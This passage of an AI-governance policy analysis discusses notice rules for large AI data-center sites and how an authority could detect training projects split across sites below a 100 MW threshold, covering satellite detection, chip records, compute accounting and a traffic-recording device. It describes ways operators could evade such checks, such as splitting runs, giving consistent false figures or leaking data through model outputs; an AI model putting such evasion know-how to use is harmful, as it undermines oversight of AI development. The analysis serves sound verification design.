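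CCIA and SIIA asked for half-yearly or annual reports, and the Chamber asked for annual ones. In the example, annual reporting would delay important news. If reports were due each January and covered only activities planned by then, X could decide on campus B in February 2029 and not report it until January 2030, six months before the campus gets power. The objection to quarterly reports is much stronger for finished sites, where each report would mostly repeat the previous one. An annual confirmation is enough for those sites, but developers should update the authority every quarter on anything still under construction.

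CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. If notice is given twelve months before the site receives power, the authority could easily wait the extra month.

### Uncertainty about who must file

Companies may find it harder to work out whether they are covered than to fill in the form. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company would have to report a cluster again each quarter if nothing had changed. The proposal's introduction promised a "simple notification" in that case, but the regulation itself provided only for companies with no reportable activities. A rule could settle this with one sentence and a box marked "no change".

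A combined rule creates further doubts, because an owner may not know what its neighbours plan, whether its customer rents computing elsewhere, or whether a link counts as dedicated. Having several tests makes this worse, since a company must be sure that none of them applies. If the authority added up the capacity, most owners would no longer face the first two doubts. To settle the remaining doubts, the authority could give a binding answer within, say, 30 days, and decline to penalise anyone who had disclosed the relevant facts.

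Leaving the definition of independence open has some benefit, because a developer could meet a precise list of conditions only on paper. But most affected companies would be trying to comply, so the rule should at least list the main evidence of independence. That could be separate grid connections, no shared dedicated network, and no common customer above a stated size.

### Sensitive locations

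A register of large AI sites would be useful to spies, thieves and saboteurs. The Commerce Department called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive", yet it proposed to receive notices by email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately gives little protection once an intruder can read the inbox. It suggested a secure portal and isolated storage with strict limits on access and copying.

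These are good objections to how the department planned to collect the information, and a competent authority could meet them. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted the reports to be exempt from public-records requests, and SIIA asked the department to clarify whether they would be. In the proposal, the department promised confidentiality under the Defense Production Act, the law it relied on, but an express exemption would have removed any doubt.

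The location of a 100 MW site is rarely much of a secret, because the building is visible from the road and in satellite images. The register adds information about how sites are connected, such as which ones train the same model, who the customer is and where the cables run. An intruder who learned that A and B depend on one link would know where to cut it. The authority should therefore ask for the link's capacity and endpoints but not its route, and store customers' names separately from the map. SIIA's general advice to collect less also applies, since it warned that too much data could make the information less valuable to the department.

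### Whether capacity is worth counting at all

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that computing power is a poor measure of an AI model's risk. Some models that take a great deal of computing could be fairly harmless, while a more capable model that takes less could be dangerous. The center wanted the Commerce Department to base its thresholds on performance instead.

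This is a strong argument against judging a finished model by the computing used to train it. It is weaker against notices for buildings, because those are due before construction. In January 2027 campus A has no chips and the AI company has no model there to test, so performance cannot trigger the notice. The authority also needs the 100 MW threshold only to learn where large training runs could take place, so that somebody can ask about them, and not to identify dangerous models.

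The center is right that such a threshold would miss capable models that need less computing. The calculation for 40,000 H100s suggests that one exempt building can do a lot of computing in a few months. An authority that cares about those models needs tests of the models as well as a register of sites.

The center conceded that collecting data would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements* (2024) supported the proposal for a similar reason and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Neither position assumes that computing measures risk precisely.

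The Center for Data Innovation's other objection concerned open-source projects, whose contributors may work informally and across borders. The proposal called for information on who owns and possesses a model's weights (its parameters), which may be unclear for such projects. A notice about a building avoids this problem because the operator files it regardless of who owns the model.

The user test could still be hard to apply to these projects. If volunteers train a model together on computers they rent in many places, as INTELLECT-1's developers did across three continents, there may be no single company that decides which jobs run. This doesn't matter at a few megawatts, because nobody would have to file. If such a project approached 100 MW, the rule would need a fallback, such as requiring whoever coordinates the training run to name the sites.

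## Finding split projects that were not declared

The combined rule works only if owners register their sites and name their customers. When they don't, an authority has to find each facility and then show that several of them belong to one project. Splitting can make the second task hard even when the first is easy. In the example with companies X, Y and Z, satellite images would probably show all four buildings, but not that one AI company uses them all. An operator might even register every site without disclosing the joint work, and the authority would still have to find the connections between them.

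### How small a facility an authority can find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellite images reliable for detecting facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW facility fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual.

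A 1 MW data center typically uses air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100 kW data center fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The 10 MW figure rests on a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centers. It found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the true detection limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that more effort or the methods of intelligence agencies might reveal smaller sites. They did not assess legal or commercial obstacles. They also caution that there is little research on deliberate concealment, and that they can't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

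Computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold 25,600 in two years (10,000 × 1.6²) without a bigger cooling plant.

Satellites can reliably detect sites of 10 MW or more, which is half the 20 MW registration tier in the combined rule, so an authority could compare images with its register and ask about any large site that is missing. If the tier were 5 MW, the authority would have to rely more on documents and people.

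### From a map of sites to a list of projects

Researchers have traced more chips to companies than to buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, but located facilities with only 15% of them. Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

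Epoch AI started with the largest sites, so the 15% was not a limit on what researchers could find. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the same percentage for 13 US data centers, which had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By September 2026, the project covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing at 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*.

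Finding a data center often doesn't reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska data center has 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It lists Google as the owner but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's researchers warn that even a perfect analysis may not reveal a data center's user, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

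Suppose an AI company trains one model at ten 10 MW sites in different regions, which together reach the 100 MW threshold. Overhead images may show an authority every site's building and cooling plant without showing any link between the sites.

There are also many more possible connections than sites. If the country has 300 data centers of about this size, they form 44,850 pairs (300 × 299 ÷ 2), and only 45 of those pairs join two of the company's sites. Suppose all 45 pairs share a construction contractor, but so do 2% of the unrelated pairs. A search for shared contractors would turn up about 940 pairs, nearly 900 of them false. If the authority then looked for a second clue, just as common in both groups and independent of the first, about 18 false pairs would remain alongside the 45 true ones.

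Real clues are rarely this independent, because companies in the same region often use the same contractors and utility. But the example shows why a single shared feature proves little and why an authority needs different kinds of records. A cluster of sites just below a threshold can suggest where to start looking.

### Evidence that connects sites

At home, an authority can get legal powers to demand most of the records it needs, but abroad it often depends on the consent of the host state (the country where the site is). The table shows where that consent matters and which methods already exist.

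| Evidence | What could connect two sites | Host state's consent | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Very little, unless the sites are neighbours | Not needed | In use |
| Chip sales records | The same buyer | Not needed for records held in the seller's country | Exist, but incomplete |
| Location checks by the chips | One buyer's chips in several places | No visit needed, but the chips must be able to respond | Proposed; needs more secure chips |
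| Power contracts and meter readings | The same customer or guarantor | Needed in most cases | Exist at utilities |
| Fibre contracts | A line from one site to the other | Needed, unless a carrier elsewhere has a copy | Exist at carriers |
| Permits and ownership records | The same parent, agent or customer | Not needed where they are public | Exist, but scattered |
| Whistleblowers | Knowledge of the whole project | Not needed to receive a report | Available |
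| Interviews and inspections | Job records and network equipment | Needed | Available wherever access is granted |
| Recording of outside traffic | Data that leaves one site and reaches the other | Needed | Design and simulation only |

Chip sales are a good starting point because there are few sellers. If one buyer orders 100,000 chips for delivery to ten addresses, the order connects those addresses, even if the buildings are under different names. An order is less informative when the buyer is a cloud company, since the chips could serve hundreds of customers.

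Sales records also don't show where chips go after they change hands. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An authority can infer from such a gap that chips have gone missing, but not which buildings they went to.

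Scher and Thiergart propose inspections or location checks to keep track of chips after a sale. Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they had access. In a location check, a chip answers messages from servers in known places, and the servers measure how long the answer takes. At the speed of light in fibre, an answer within two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. That would not distinguish campus A from campus B, which are 50 kilometres apart. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

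Electricity use can reveal a large facility but not necessarily its purpose. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 MW, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills have steady loads too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the utility's records. Contracts are more useful than meter readings for linking sites to one another, especially if one company guarantees the bills at several of them.

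A contract for a dedicated fibre line is probably the most direct documentary evidence of a split project, since it has to specify both ends of the line. However, a link alone doesn't prove that the sites are used for joint training.

Permits are often public but hard to search. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* notes that the United States has no downloadable public queue for planned data centers, as it does for power plants, and that holding companies often hide who is behind the projects. A national register would save the authority much of this searching, at least for the sites it lists.

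Employees may know that several sites belong to one project even when no single document shows it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but they consider their effectiveness uncertain because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. Small sites also have fewer employees who could come forward. A technician at one of the ten sites might know nothing about the other nine, while the people who schedule the training jobs would know about all of them. A reporting channel should therefore be open to the AI developer's staff as well as to data-center workers. In the European Union, a 2019 directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

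An inspector with access to two suspected sites could compare their job records and examine the equipment at each end of any link between them. Agreements among states would have to guarantee this access in advance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international verification, and six include challenge inspections, which one party can request when it suspects a violation.

### Working back from the model

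An authority can also start with a finished model and ask whether the declared sites could have trained it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, takes this approach. It concerns the EU AI Act, which requires a developer to notify the Commission of a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train.

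One method is to estimate the number of operations twice. The first estimate uses the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. The second uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. If the developer leaves out a site, the first estimate will be lower than the second.

Comparing the two estimates works much better for projects split into many parts. If a developer declares one of two equal sites, the second estimate will be about twice the first, but Erben and colleagues note that the two methods can differ by that much even when the developer reports honestly. If it declares one of ten equal sites, the estimates will differ by a factor of about ten, and they treat a factor of more than ten as implausible. The comparison relies on what the developer discloses about the model, so a developer that gave consistent false figures would pass.

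Cloud companies could provide an independent check because they already record customers' computing for billing. But a developer could divide its training among several companies. If a rule required them to identify customers above a certain size, the developer could stay below that size at each one. The authority would need to combine the companies' records under one customer number. The EU faces a further obstacle because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest cooperation with other governments or voluntary disclosure.

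The authority could also compare the register with outside estimates of a company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes such estimates for five leading developers, based on their power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' reports. If an estimate put a developer's use at 500 MW and the register showed 400 MW, the authority could ask where the other 100 MW was. The difference would not prove that a site was missing from the register, because the estimates are too uncertain and some of the capacity could be abroad.

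### Adding up unexplained hours

Verification proposals often rely on compute accounting. An operator explains what its chips did, and an inspector checks whether the unexplained time could have been enough for a prohibited or undeclared training run. Baker and colleagues propose using power meters and other sensors to estimate a data center's total computing, then comparing that estimate with the declared jobs.

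For split projects, the inspector has to add up the unexplained time across sites. Suppose each of the ten sites has 10,000 H100s that work at 40% of their maximum speed, and each operator leaves 10% of a year's chip time unexplained. At one site, that is enough for:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 million seconds ≈ 1.25 × 10^25 operations

If the authority is looking for runs of more than 10^26 operations, each site passes because its unexplained time is enough for only an eighth of such a run. But the ten sites together have enough for 1.25 × 10^26 operations, which an inspector who checked each site separately would miss.

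The total shows only that a joint run was possible, since the unexplained hours could have been repairs or idle time at ten independent companies. An authority could demand more complete records or check whether the unexplained hours fell on the same days.

### What traffic between sites could show

Koopmanschap and Barten consider outside traffic a weak sign of training because the exchanges between chips stay on a cluster's internal network. But in a split project, some of those exchanges have to travel between sites. In the earlier example of a model with a trillion parameters, each exchange sent 2 terabytes in one direction. An inspector who could measure the link might see large transfers repeating in step with the training.

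The measurement would usually require access to the operator's or carrier's equipment, because the link may be private and encrypted. Large transfers can be backups rather than training traffic. Scher and Thiergart point to training methods that exchange data less often, so light traffic would not prove that the sites worked separately.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would record all data entering and leaving a data center without revealing its contents to the inspector. Every outside connection would pass through the device, which would calculate a hash for each batch of data. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes and can't be used to reconstruct the data. The inspector would receive the hashes, and the operator would store the data.

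Later, the inspector could pick a hash and demand the matching data. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, which would repeat the declared computation and check that it produced the same hash. The inspector could check a random sample instead of every record. If 0.1% of the records were false, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

The paper deals mainly with traffic between a data center and customers who use a finished model. The idea could also help show that two sites are linked, although nobody has tested this use. If devices at both sites grouped the data in the same way, a batch sent from one to the other would produce the same hash at each. Matching hashes would show that the sites exchanged data, and the inspector could ask for a sample to be examined to see whether it came from training.

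It would probably also cost more. For a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The ten links between two training sites in the earlier example have a combined capacity of 2,000 Gbit/s, so they could carry about 7,900 petabytes a year if always full. Drives to store that much would cost about €141 million at the same price per petabyte.

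The device would not stop every leak. In the worst case, the operator of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 Mbit/s of data in a model's answers, enough to send out a finished 1-terabyte model in under three days. But sending the 2 terabytes for a single training exchange would take 4.6 days at that speed, compared with 53 seconds over a 300 Gbit/s link. The remaining leak therefore matters much more for keeping a finished model inside a data center than for detecting sites that exchange data after every batch.

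All this assumes that the inspector knows about the data center and that no other connection leaves it. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly exclude undeclared facilities. The device therefore cannot find undeclared sites, but it is useful when an operator has declared its sites and denies that they work together.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

The traffic recorder exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical data-center connection carries 100 Gbit/s, roughly 2,500 times as much. Other devices already do parts of the job at full speed, and stock exchanges use similar equipment to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, but nobody has shown that the combined system resists a determined operator.

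Other technical proposals are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues say that analyzing the data exchanged between chips and building secure clusters that both sides trust are still open research problems. They expect operators to be able to get around checks built into or attached to chips until research advances substantially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the approaches it reviewed needed years of work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 promising mechanisms, some of them for identifying covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Drafters should therefore not write a rule that depends on any of these technologies working.

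A simpler technical measure could help operators who want to show that their sites are independent. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that the chips can still run models for users but can't efficiently train a model together with chips elsewhere. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access to check the limit.

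A site with 10,000 chips would need about 32 Gbit/s to serve customers, given the output speed and inefficient data format that Cankaya and colleagues assume. If its connection were limited to that speed, sending 2 terabytes to another site would take 500 seconds. That delay would make frequent exchanges impractical for a model of that size, but the limit would be less effective against smaller models or methods that exchange data rarely. If the site used a more compact format, the limit could be much lower. An authority could accept such a limit as evidence of separate networks under the combined rule, but not as proof of separate customers.

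In the meantime, the authority's main tool is its power to ask questions. Under the combined rule, sites joined by a dedicated link are presumed to be one project unless the parties show that they are separate, but this presumption doesn't cover ten distant sites with no known link. The law should therefore let the authority question any suspected common customer when at least two different kinds of evidence point to it, such as chip orders and a fibre contract. The customer would have to list every site it uses for the same model, and a false answer would be an offence. The authority could then check that list against sales records, power contracts and the sites themselves, instead of searching through 44,850 pairs of sites.
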